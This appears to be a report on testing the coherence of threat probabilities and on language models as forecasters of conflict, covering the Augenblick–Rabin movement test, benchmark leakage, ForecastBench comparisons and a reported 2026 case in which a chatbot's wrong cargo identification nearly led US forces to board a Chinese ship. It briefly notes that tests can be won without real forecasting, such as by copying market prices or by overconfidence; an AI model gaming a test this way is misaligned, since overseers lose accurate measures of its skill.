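When a threat probability jumps from 2% to 80% overnight, officials have to decide quickly whether the jump reflects a real event or only a problem in the system. Checking the system's calibration would take years. But anyone can check a series of probabilities for a single event much sooner, without knowing the evidence behind it, because there is a limit to how much a sound probability moves on average. The economists Augenblick and Rabin turned this limit into a statistical test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019; published in a journal in 2021).

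### Today's probability and tomorrow's

A series of probabilities is coherent if each one follows from the last by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Today's probability then equals the average of the values it might take tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose the probability of an attack by 31 December is 2% today, and new satellite pictures arrive tomorrow. There is a 10% chance that they will show loaded ammunition trucks, which would raise the probability to 11%, and a 90% chance that they won't, which would lower it to 1%. The weighted average is 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2%. If it were 5%, a forecaster who knew this would have reason to say 5% today.

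The probability in this example is much more likely to fall than to rise, but the occasional rise is big enough to balance the frequent falls on average. Mathematicians call a series with this balance a martingale.

### How much movement to expect

Augenblick and Rabin measure belief movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), the formula that Murphy applied to the base rate. Uncertainty is 0.25 at 50%, 0.0196 at 2%, and zero at 0% or 100%.

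If today's probability is *p* and tomorrow's is *q*, the movement is (*q* − *p*)² and the fall in uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting the second from the first and simplifying gives

*movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)*

Today's *p* is a known number, so 2*p* − 1 is too, and in a coherent series *p* − *q* averages zero. The expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. This holds for every step, so the expected movement over a whole series is the uncertainty at the start minus the expected uncertainty at the end. If the series runs until everyone knows whether the event happened, the uncertainty at the end is zero, and

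*expected movement = p(1 − p)*

where *p* is the starting probability.

For example, the chance that two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which is 0.25 × 0.75.

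A system's probability of an attack by a fixed date might go from 2% to 60%, 5%, 70% and finally 0%, when the date passes without an attack. The movement is 0.58² + 0.55² + 0.65² + 0.70², or about 1.55. The expected movement was 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, so the probability moved about 79 times as much as expected.

### Why one series proves little

Movement is never negative, so it can reach 79 times its average in at most 1 case in 79. A coherent system would therefore produce a series with this much movement at most 1.3% of the time, so seeing one is a good reason to look for a fault. But a ministry that follows 195 countries, each starting at 2%, might still get two or three such series from a coherent system, and those are the ones people would notice.

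The main test therefore uses many series. It subtracts the fall in uncertainty from the movement at each step, then checks whether the average difference is too far from zero to be due to chance. Unresolved questions can be included because the rule holds for any part of a series.

Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using this test only when the total movement is at least 3. Questions that start at 50% have an expected movement of 0.25 each, so 12 are enough. If they start at 2%, about 153 are needed, and even then the test would detect only large faults. If each probability moved from 2% to 0% or 100% in a single step, it would take about 4,700 questions to distinguish 20% excess movement from chance.

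Passing the test is also weak evidence that a forecast is good. A forecast that stays at 2% until the deadline will pass if about 2% of such events happen, even though it gives no warning of the ones that do. The test can't detect bad updates that start from exactly 50%, because 2*p* − 1 is then zero.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still break the rule. For example, an analyst might forget everything overnight and work out the probability each morning from that day's report alone. If he does the sums correctly, events he rates at 20% will happen 20% of the time. But his figure will keep swinging from day to day, and its movement will grow far beyond what the rule allows.

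### How often a forecast can reach 80%

A related rule limits how often a low probability can become a high one. Suppose a coherent system forecasts 1,000 events, each starting at 2%, so about 20 will happen. When a forecast reaches 80%, the event should happen 80% of the time. If 25 forecasts reach 80%, they account for all 20 events, so no more than 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%, can reach 80% at any time before the deadline. In general, the share that can reach a probability *h* from a starting probability *p* is at most *p* / *h*.

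If 100 of the 1,000 series reached 80%, either the spikes were too high or the starting figure of 2% was too low. Analysts could find out which by also counting the events that followed.

The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a quick check on a single jump. At 2% the odds are 2 to 98, and at 80% they are 80 to 20, which is 196 times as high. The jump therefore requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 196, meaning evidence 196 times as likely if the threat is real as if it is not. An official who sees this jump should ask what that evidence was.

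| Starting probability | Largest share of series that can reach 80% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 80% | Highest possible false-alarm rate of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 6 | 17% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 36 | 2.8% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 196 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.125% | 3,996 | 0.025% |

The last column assumes that the evidence always appears when the threat is real. Few kinds of evidence are reliable enough for the bottom two rows. Even the border alarm from the start of this report, with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, would raise a 2% probability only to 67%.

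Several weaker pieces of evidence can together justify the jump, because the likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply. Two such reports with a ratio of 14 each are enough, since 14 × 14 = 196.

### Innocent causes of a jump

A probability can jump too far if the system counts the same report twice. One report with a likelihood ratio of 14 should raise a probability from 2% to 22%. If a second news agency repeats the report and the software treats the copy as new evidence, the probability rises to 80%. To check for this, an analyst can trace the reports to their origins, remove the copies and run the system again.

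A change in the data feed can also make the probability jump. If a supplier adds 200 local newspapers to its collection, the number of reported clashes may double in a week even though the number of actual clashes hasn't changed. The analyst can check whether the total number of articles also rose, and whether the probability jumped in quiet countries that the new papers cover. A feed that stops working can also distort the probability if the software records missing reports as zeros.

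The operators may also have installed a new version of the model. They can measure the effect by running the new version on yesterday's data. If it gives 75% where the old version gave 2%, most of the jump came from the software. Keeping the old version running for a few months makes this comparison easy.

The fourth possibility is that test data caused the jump. In November 1979, data from an exercise appeared on NORAD's live screens. Somebody needs to ask whether a test is under way and whether the original sensors or sources also show the threat.

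Finding one of these faults removes the reason for the jump, but the earlier risk remains. An analyst who discovers a duplicated report should return to the earlier estimate of 22%, not to zero.

Until someone has checked a jump for faults, the possibility of one should lower the probability. Suppose that 25 of every 1,000 series can properly reach 80%, and faults push another 10 there. The event would then follow in only about 20 of the 35 cases, so the probability initially assigned after a jump to 80% should be no higher than 57%.

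### Fixed and rolling deadlines

The movement test needs a fixed event and a fixed deadline, such as "an attack by 31 December". In quiet times, the probability should fall as the deadline approaches. If the daily risk is constant, a 2% chance over 30 days falls to about 1% after 15 quiet days.

A probability for "the next 30 days" refers to a new event each day, as one day drops out of the period and another enters, so it can properly move much more than *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose an ultimatum expires on 1 October, with an 18% chance of an attack on that day, and the risk from everything else is 2% a month. The 30-day probability stays at 2% until 1 October comes within range, when it jumps to about 20%. If the day passes without an attack, it falls back to 2%. The two changes add up to a movement of 0.06, about three times the expected amount for a fixed question that starts at 2%. The system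 has made no mistake, and the first jump was predictable from the date of the deadline.

Operators who publish a rolling figure can make it testable by also publishing the probability for a fixed date. Some systems already produce suitable series. In September, October and November, for example, VIEWS makes forecasts for December. The simple rule applies if these forecasts give the probability that deaths will pass a threshold. If they give an expected number of deaths, the expected movement equals the fall in the forecast's variance, so the test also needs a measure of the forecast's spread.

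### What the data showed

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasters in the geopolitical tournament that included the Good Judgment Project, to a baseball algorithm and to a betting market. In the table, a ratio of 1 means the probabilities moved as much as they should have.

| Source | Changes in probability | Events | Movement relative to expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,408 geopolitical forecasters, 2011–2014 | 593,218 | 291 | 1.20 |
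| FanGraphs baseball forecasts, 2006–2010 | 926,083 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair sports betting, 2006–2014 | 7,422,530 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

The geopolitical forecasters moved their probabilities too much, by 20% on average. This seems to have been a personal habit, because among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. Careless reporting is a poor explanation, because forecasters who believed a probability was 50% would typically have had to misreport it by about 13 percentage points.

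Ordinary human overreaction, with its 20% excess, would raise the expected movement of a 2% question only from 0.0196 to 0.0235, whereas the invented series moved 79 times as much as expected. A series that swings between 5% and 70% therefore needs another explanation, such as bad luck or a fault.

FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site, estimates a team's chance of winning from what happened in similar situations over roughly the past ten years. Its probabilities moved 7% too little, though Augenblick and Rabin still think the algorithm is well calibrated. One explanation they suggest is that the game had changed, making leads that used to win 90% of the time safer. A conflict model that relies on old wars could have the same weakness.

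Betfair's prices moved about 5% too much, but most of the excess came from very small trades. Excluding trades below 1% of the average size reduced the excess to about 1%.

Small random errors matter more for rare events. Suppose a system's true probability stays near 2%, but each day's published figure has an independent random error of typically one percentage point. The errors then add 0.0002 to the movement per day on average, so after 98 days they have added as much movement as the whole series should produce. Using weekly instead of daily figures removes most of this noise without affecting the expected movement. If the excess movement shrinks sharply, random error was probably the cause.

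Larger markets can do worse on this test than Betfair. Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, adapted it to options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. They corrected for trading noise and allowed for the extra that investors will pay for protection against losses. The probabilities implied by the option prices still moved more than any plausible level of risk aversion could explain, and sometimes more than any level could.

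### Weak and strong signals

Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average ratio. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Their explanation is that people usually know whether a piece of news should raise or lower a probability but can only guess by how much, so they treat all news as if it were closer to average strength.

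In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks and estimated which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in proportions that varied from round to round. When the card was very weak evidence, people treated it as about twice as strong as it was. As the evidence got stronger, they switched from overreacting to underreacting at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

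The fitted formula is *perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76*, where strength is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. If each of the KGB's fortnightly reports had a likelihood ratio of 1.06, twenty of them should have multiplied the odds of an attack by about three. According to the formula, people would have multiplied the odds by nearly eight.

People make the opposite error with strong evidence and update too little. They would treat a likelihood ratio of 196 as about 23, and would raise a probability of 2% to 32% when they should raise it to 80%. This is an extrapolation, because the strongest card in the experiment had a ratio of about 20.

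The pattern also appeared outside card games. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans to update a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the proper weight. In betting markets and S&P 500 options, probabilities moved too much when the outcome was a long time away. In the last two weeks before an option expired, they moved about the right amount or too little.

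If estimates followed a similar pattern in a crisis, they would swing too much on the daily news months before a possible war, then rise too slowly when troops are loading ammunition. These errors could offset each other and leave a single ratio for the whole period near 1, so it is better to run the movement test separately for forecasts made far from the deadline and those made close to it.

Signal strength is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people given the same information underreact when they infer a hidden state and overreact when they forecast a future outcome. A crisis analyst does both, inferring whether a government has already decided to attack and forecasting whether it will. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which people overreact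 when the situation is complex and the signals are noisy, as in most crises.

### When a smooth series is the fault

A serious objection to distrusting jumps is that real crises produce decisive evidence. If an attack comes without warning, a coherent probability of attack goes straight from 2% to 100%. Although the forecaster has made no mistake, the movement is 0.96, which is 49 times the expected amount.

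The average movement includes large jumps like this one. In 1,000 questions that start at 2%, the total expected movement is 19.6. If all 20 attacks come as complete surprises, they account for 19.2 of it. An official who dismissed every big jump as a fault would also dismiss the jumps caused by real attacks, which the system was built to detect.

A probability can also be too smooth. Suppose new evidence justifies a lasting move from 2% to 80%, but the operators publish a ten-day average to avoid alarming people. The published figure would be 9.8% on the first day and would not pass 50% until the seventh. Its movement would be 0.06 instead of 0.61, so it would look much more stable. But anyone who knew about the averaging could predict on the second day that the figure would keep rising, which means it was too low.

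A single smooth series of probabilities may be sound, because some risks fade gradually. If an attack is equally likely on each day before a deadline, a coherent probability will shrink a little after every quiet day. Augenblick and Rabin show that no single series can move so little that it rules out coherent updating. An operator who suspects excessive smoothing needs many series, or can look for a run of changes in the same direction after each important piece of news.

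The likelihood-ratio check also works on a probability that does not change. If a system's estimate stays at 2% after a neighbouring country has flown its diplomats home, the implied ratio is 1. That would be right only if the diplomats were as likely to leave in a quiet week as before an attack.

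## Language models as forecasters of conflict

A language model learns from text to predict which words come next, and can then answer questions on almost any subject. An official who asks one about a border crisis gets a percentage and a page of reasons within a minute, without anyone first collecting data or building a model of war. Most tests of language models as forecasters mix questions about war with questions about elections, share prices and the weather, so a good overall score may be weak evidence of how well a model forecasts war.

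### Four ways to get a probability

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one. The model writes "15%" as it writes any other text, and nothing in the process checks how often events given 15% have happened. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, put 100 questions to four models. When they asked only for a percentage, the answers were on average 13 percentage points away from 50%. An answer near 50% does little harm when an event is about as likely as not, but it is far too high for an attack with a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

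Most models add some randomness to their answers, so operators can also ask the same question many times and take the average. This removes the random scatter but leaves any error that the answers share. If the answers scatter around 20% and the correct figure is 2%, the average of a thousand will still be about 20%. If operators instead count "yes" and "no" answers, a model that leans towards "no" may give that answer every time, making the estimated probability of an unlikely attack zero.

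A third method uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes". Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and operators with access to these figures can look up the one for "yes". This figure measures how likely the word is to come next in the text, rather than how likely the event is. It can change with the wording of the question, and it is lower when the model also assigns probability to similar answers such as "likely" and "probably". Like a classifier's confidence score, it can be used as a threat probability only after somebody has compared such figures with outcomes.

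The fourth method is to train the model on questions whose answers are known. This does use outcomes, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains how it can go wrong. If a model has just been trained on who won an election, it can use that to work out who won the primaries, so the training rewards recall instead of forecasting. Putting the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model is trained to forecast only a short way ahead. If the answer to 40% of the training questions was "yes", the model may also apply that base rate to wars.

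### What tests on past events can hide

A fair way to test a language model's forecasts is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes. That can take years, so researchers usually ask about past events and try to withhold the outcomes from the model. Leakage, which inflated the scores of several civil-war models, is harder to prevent with language models because the outcome may be in their training text.

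Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues warn against relying on it. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of 15 November. It may have guessed, because news reports in October had already discussed the visit.

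Letting the model search old news is another way for later information to leak in. Date filters fail when somebody updates a page without changing its date, and today's search engine may rank old pages by what became important later. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

The choice of questions can reveal the answer even to a model with no information about the outcome. One test set contained only questions settled by January 2024, including whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. The answer had to be "yes", because the question could not have been settled as "no" until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in that set had this fault, as did at least 10% in another. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news stories are also biased, because journalists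 report attacks but rarely quiet weeks.

Tests can also reward overconfidence. Suppose that 50 questions all depend on whether one war starts, and the chance of that is 10%. If there is no war, a forecaster that says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.01, while one that says 0% gets a perfect score of 0. The overconfident forecaster wins nine times out of ten, although its average score over many such tests would be worse (0.10 against 0.09).

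The Brier score also gives little credit for skill with rare events when a test mixes them with common ones. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 50 questions are even bets and 50 have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events and guesses on the others scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the even bets gets a better score, about 0.10, even though a ministry worried about a surprise attack would want the first forecaster.

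Live tests, in which everyone answers before the outcome is known, prevent outcomes from leaking. They don't fix the last two problems, and they add a new way to do well without forecasting, which is to copy the price from a prediction market.

### Live tests against human forecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the main live comparison between language models and human forecasters. Its human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the rest from databases covering share prices, economic statistics, conflict events and other subjects.

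In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and still outperformed every model, the best of which was GPT-4.5. In 2026, the institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which notes that the models' confidence intervals overlap substantially. It also notes that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

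ForecastBench now reports a Brier Index, on which 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible, according to Epoch AI. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by the AI company Lightning Rod, gives the median superforecaster 69.3% overall, still narrowly in first place. The gap was wider on market questions, where Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the superforecasters at 80.3% and the nearest AI system at 75.8%.

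The scale's three fixed points fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score). If the scale uses this formula, the overall 69.3% corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.094, and the two market figures correspond to about 0.039 and 0.059. The superforecasters have made no new forecasts since 2024, so any change from the earlier 0.081 must come from the scoring or from questions that have resolved since.

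Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in disputing claims that language models match them, but some of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the models keep improving while the human score dates from 2024. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually beat the human score by luck. If 20 entries each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 64%.

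The weighting adds more uncertainty. According to *The copier line*, the overall score is a plain average of the market and database scores, but the superforecasters' scores are based on only 57 resolved market questions and 521 database questions. Each market question therefore counts about nine times as much as a database question. The results support the claim that the best models are now close to superforecasters on ForecastBench's mix of questions, but not the claim that they are better.

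None of these figures measures how well models forecast conflict specifically. In a count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from ACLED, a project that records political violence and protests. But the headline scores separate only market questions from database questions, so they don't show results for conflict apart from other topics, such as weather. The ACLED questions are also about whether recorded violence will increase in a particular place, and a model might do well on them by following recent counts and still be unable to warn of a new war.

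Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI bots answer the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bots scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 relative to the professionals in the four quarters from the third quarter of 2024 to the second of 2025. Negative scores mean the bots did worse. Only the second result was close enough to zero to be explained by chance. These tournaments took place before the claim of parity on ForecastBench, but the same piece reports that the professionals also led individual bots on the leaderboard at the time of publication.

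### Forecasting a war as it unfolded

Li, Li and Zhou tested five models in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026), using the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. They picked 11 turning points between 27 February and 6 March and gave the models news articles dated before each one. They asked the models 42 questions, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Two researchers read every answer and recorded its final probability.

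For each question, Li and colleagues took the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. They averaged the gaps and subtracted the result from 1. The study's average score of 0.72 therefore means that the models missed by 28 percentage points on average, not that they were 72% accurate. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.50, and one who always answered 100% would score the share of events that happened, which would be 0.71 if 30 of the 42 did.

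This measure also rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the score. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome for each question in their results gives an average Brier score of about 0.13 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The models had some skill, though a fairer comparison would be with always forecasting the share of events that happened.

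The models did best on economic questions, averaging 0.79 on the study's own measure. They scored 0.74 on the outbreak of the war and 0.67 on its spread to other countries and on political leadership. Six of the 42 questions, all about government decisions, account for over half of the total squared error. On two of them, whether Iran would leave its nuclear non-proliferation commitments and whether the United States could send ground troops, all five models were on the wrong side of 50%. An official who consulted all five would have been misled by their agreement. The models were given the same articles, so their agreement was no more independent than that of NORAD's four screens.

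Li and colleagues chose a war that began after the models' training to prevent leakage, but some seems to have occurred anyway. One question, set on 28 February just after the first strikes, was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the probability at 95% and cited Iranian missile strikes on American bases, which were the retaliation in question. It also cited the appointment of a new supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March. The most likely cause is that news sites updated their articles after the date shown on them.

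The questions also lacked deadlines. Li and colleagues counted whatever had happened by the time they wrote, allowing at least a week. All 42 questions concern one war, so they provide far less evidence about the next crisis than 42 questions about separate crises would.

### Sorting reports of violence

*Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (Muki and Owolabi, 2026) tested models on classifying past events rather than forecasting. It gave them 1,000 ACLED reports from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, and asked them to assign each event to one of six types, such as a battle, a riot or violence against civilians. A confidence of 90% therefore meant a 90% chance that the label was correct, and did not measure the chance of violence next month.

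Four small general-purpose models labelled 62% to 70% of the Cameroonian events correctly and 65% to 79% of the Nigerian ones. Two models with extra training on African conflict reports got 94% to 97% right.

Muki and Owolabi recalibrated the confidence scores after training, using two methods that would also work on forecasts. Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds by a number fitted to past cases. If that number is 2, a score of 90% becomes 75%. Isotonic regression fits a rising curve that maps each score to the share of past cases that were correct.

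Both methods need many past outcomes. Muki and Owolabi had a correct label for every report, but someone recalibrating forecasts of new wars might have only a few dozen onsets.

Labelling errors can still distort forecasts, because early-warning systems rely on records of past violence. Adding phrases that portray an armed group as illegitimate changed up to 67% of the general-purpose models' labels for Cameroon and up to 34% for Nigeria. If journalists began to use harsher words for the same fighting, a system that used such a model's labels could report a wave of attacks on civilians that never took place.

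### Base rates and Bayes' rule in the prompt

Telling a model to consider the base rate, an obvious remedy for base-rate neglect, improved forecasts only slightly in one study. Schoenegger and colleagues tested 37 variations on their plain request for a forecast. Asking first for the historical frequency of similar events improved the Brier score by 0.011, and asking in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur improved it by 0.014. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the gains were around 5% or 6%. Neither was statistically significant in the main analysis, though both were in a simpler one.

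Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning made their score worse by 0.03, a significant difference. The average distance of their answers from 50% rose from 13 to 20 percentage points, but the answers were no better informed. In a follow-up, a prompt written by superforecasters, which asked for odds under several conditions, also made the forecasts worse.

The study doesn't establish why this happened. One plausible reason is that Bayes' rule needs likelihood ratios, and a model that has no data will make them up. If it starts at 2% and makes up a ratio of 10 for each of two pieces of evidence that largely overlap, it reaches 67%. The arithmetic is correct, but the ratios have no basis and the shared evidence is counted twice. The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

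Analysts are probably safer working out the base rate themselves and giving it to the model. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked a model for the chances that a share's daily return would fall within various ranges. Its answers became more consistent with one another when they supplied the frequencies for the past 60 days, but much less consistent when they told the model to count the frequencies itself. Consistent answers can still be inaccurate, and the result may not apply to wars, but supplying the base rate has no obvious drawback.

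### Combining a language model with another forecast

Governments often already have a forecast from a statistical system or a market, so they need to know whether a language model would improve it. A language model can do so even if it is less accurate on its own. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested this with four models on 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts after recalibration (about 0.095 against 0.076). Combining the two improved the existing forecasts by 3.35%.

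The simplest version of their method moves the existing forecast part of the way towards the language model's:

*combined forecast = existing forecast + λ × (model's forecast − existing forecast)*

The best value of λ depends on whether the model tends to disagree with the existing forecast in the right direction, which can be estimated from past cases. In each case, the disagreement is the model's forecast minus the existing one, and the error is the existing forecast minus the outcome. The best λ is minus the average product of disagreement and error, divided by the average squared disagreement.

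Suppose a statistical system gives each of 100 countries a 10% chance of war, and ten go to war. A language model gives 40% to 20 of the countries, six of which go to war, and 20% to the other 80, four of which do. Its probabilities are far too high, and its Brier score of 0.100 is worse than the statistical system's 0.090. But the countries it rated higher went to war more often. The formula gives a λ of 0.31, so the combined forecasts are 19% for the first group and 13% for the second, with a Brier score of 0.0875.

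When Tiwari and colleagues showed a model the existing forecast before asking for its own, the benefit of combining the two fell by about half. An analyst should therefore get the model's estimate before showing it any others. Corrections to the existing forecasts were larger for markets with few traders and for small crowds, perhaps because those forecasts had missed more information.

Only 520 of the questions used a statistical forecast, and those covered share prices, economic data and weather as well as conflict. The models also had no access to news. The result is good evidence that combining forecasts can work, but weak evidence about how much a language model would add to a system such as VIEWS.

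Bayesian networks might also improve forecasts. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving each variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, Martin (2026) applied them to 694,442 forecasts made by people in the Good Judgment Project's tournament, not to forecasts by language models. A weighted average of the forecasts did best, with an AUC of 0.985, although Martin had expected the networks to beat it.

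Martin also made the average more extreme by raising its odds to the power of 1.5, which turns 80% into 89% and 2% into 0.3%. This adjustment can't have affected the AUC, but it would matter a great deal for a rare threat.

### Checks that need no outcome

An analyst can check whether a model's forecasts are consistent without waiting to see whether a war breaks out. The analyst asks about the same danger in several ways, each in a new session so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and then checks the answers for contradictions.

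| Question | Model's answer | What it implies for an attack by 31 December |
|---|---|---|
| Will A attack B by 31 December? | 12% | 12% |
| Will 31 December pass without A attacking B? | 82% | 18% |
| Will A attack B by 31 March? | 10% | at most 10% |
| Will A attack B with ground troops by 31 December? | 14% | at least 14% |
| Will A use military force against B before the new year? | 20% | 20% |

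The probabilities of an attack and of no attack must add up to 100%, but here they add up to 94%. An attack can't be less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one, and a ground attack can't be more likely than an attack of any kind. The last question is a rewording of the first, so it should get the same answer. If the ministry's threshold for evacuating is 15%, its decision would depend on how the question was worded.

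Another check uses the rule that today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. If the model gives a 40% chance that A will close the border, a 20% chance of attack if it does and a 5% chance if it does not, its overall probability of attack should be 11%.

Contradictions in a model's probabilities can be measured by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. Suppose the model's probabilities were prices for contracts that pay $1. A trader could buy "attack" for 12 cents and "no attack" for 82 cents, 94 cents in total, and collect $1 whatever happened, for a certain profit of 6 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar computed the largest guaranteed profit across all of a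 model's answers, relative to the total stake.

The size of the gap between two answers can be misleading when probabilities are small. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used a logarithmic measure that treats a gap between 1% and 7% as about eight times as serious as one between 50% and 56%. That suits rare threats, since 7% is seven times as high as 1%. Some variation between runs is normal, so an analyst should ask each question several times before concluding that two answers conflict.

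Models whose forecasts are less consistent with each other also tend to be less accurate. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by incoherence and by Brier score on their share-price questions, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues (2024) used questions from forecasting sites and news stories. They found correlations with accuracy above 0.9 for some consistency checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but little relationship for others.

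Both studies compared models with one another, so they support choosing the more coherent of two models but don't show that a model's coherent answers are more accurate than its incoherent ones. A coherent model can also be badly wrong. For example, a model that always assigns 0% to an attack and 100% to no attack would always pass the first check.

Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, and that adding a real news headline about the company also increased it. An analyst can test for this by adding a sentence irrelevant to the threat, such as one about the weather in the capital, and checking whether the probability changes.

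Forcing the answers to agree does not seem to improve the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers to related questions until they are consistent. It did better on the consistency checks they had tuned it for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. In the example above, settling on 15% would remove the contradictions between the first, second and last answers, but there is no good reason to think 15% would be closer to the truth than 12% or 20%.

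## Two reported cases from the Iran conflicts of 2025 and 2026

Software may have influenced military action connected with Iran in two reported cases. Unlike researchers who test language models, the public knows almost nothing about which system was used, what it was asked or what it answered. In 2026 a chatbot apparently misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, and American forces prepared to board it. The evidence for the chatbot's role is fairly good. Commentators also claim, on poor evidence, that an algorithm produced a finding against Iran just before Israel attacked the country in 2025.

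### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described for CNN an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* retells CNN's account in enough detail to trace the error:

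1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about this intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which went out to military officials.
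5. The military prepared to intercept the ship.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it, and stopped.

Four unnamed sources described the plan to intercept the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board it and that aircraft were in the air. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes both details to all four. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other press accounts also rely on CNN, so they don't confirm one another, as was the case with NORAD's four screens.

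Some accounts also made the story more dramatic. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the military nearly attacked the ship, and the headline of TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* calls the suspected components "nuclear arms". The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Boarding the ship might or might not have led to fighting.

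A similar mistake happened in 1993, long before chatbots, when the United States claimed that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The mistake damaged relations with China but did not start a war, partly because the search took place in port with China's agreement.

### What remains unknown

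CNN could not find out what the Chinese ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The two kinds may differ little, since a former senior official described the government's tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii had issued a statement when that article appeared.

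Accounts also differ on who combined the sources. In most, the chatbot did, but in The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave it a mixture of secret and public material. If the chatbot searched government databases itself, it may have retrieved a message about a different ship. If the analyst chose the material, the selection may have been misleading. These faults need different fixes, and only a log of the session would show which one occurred.

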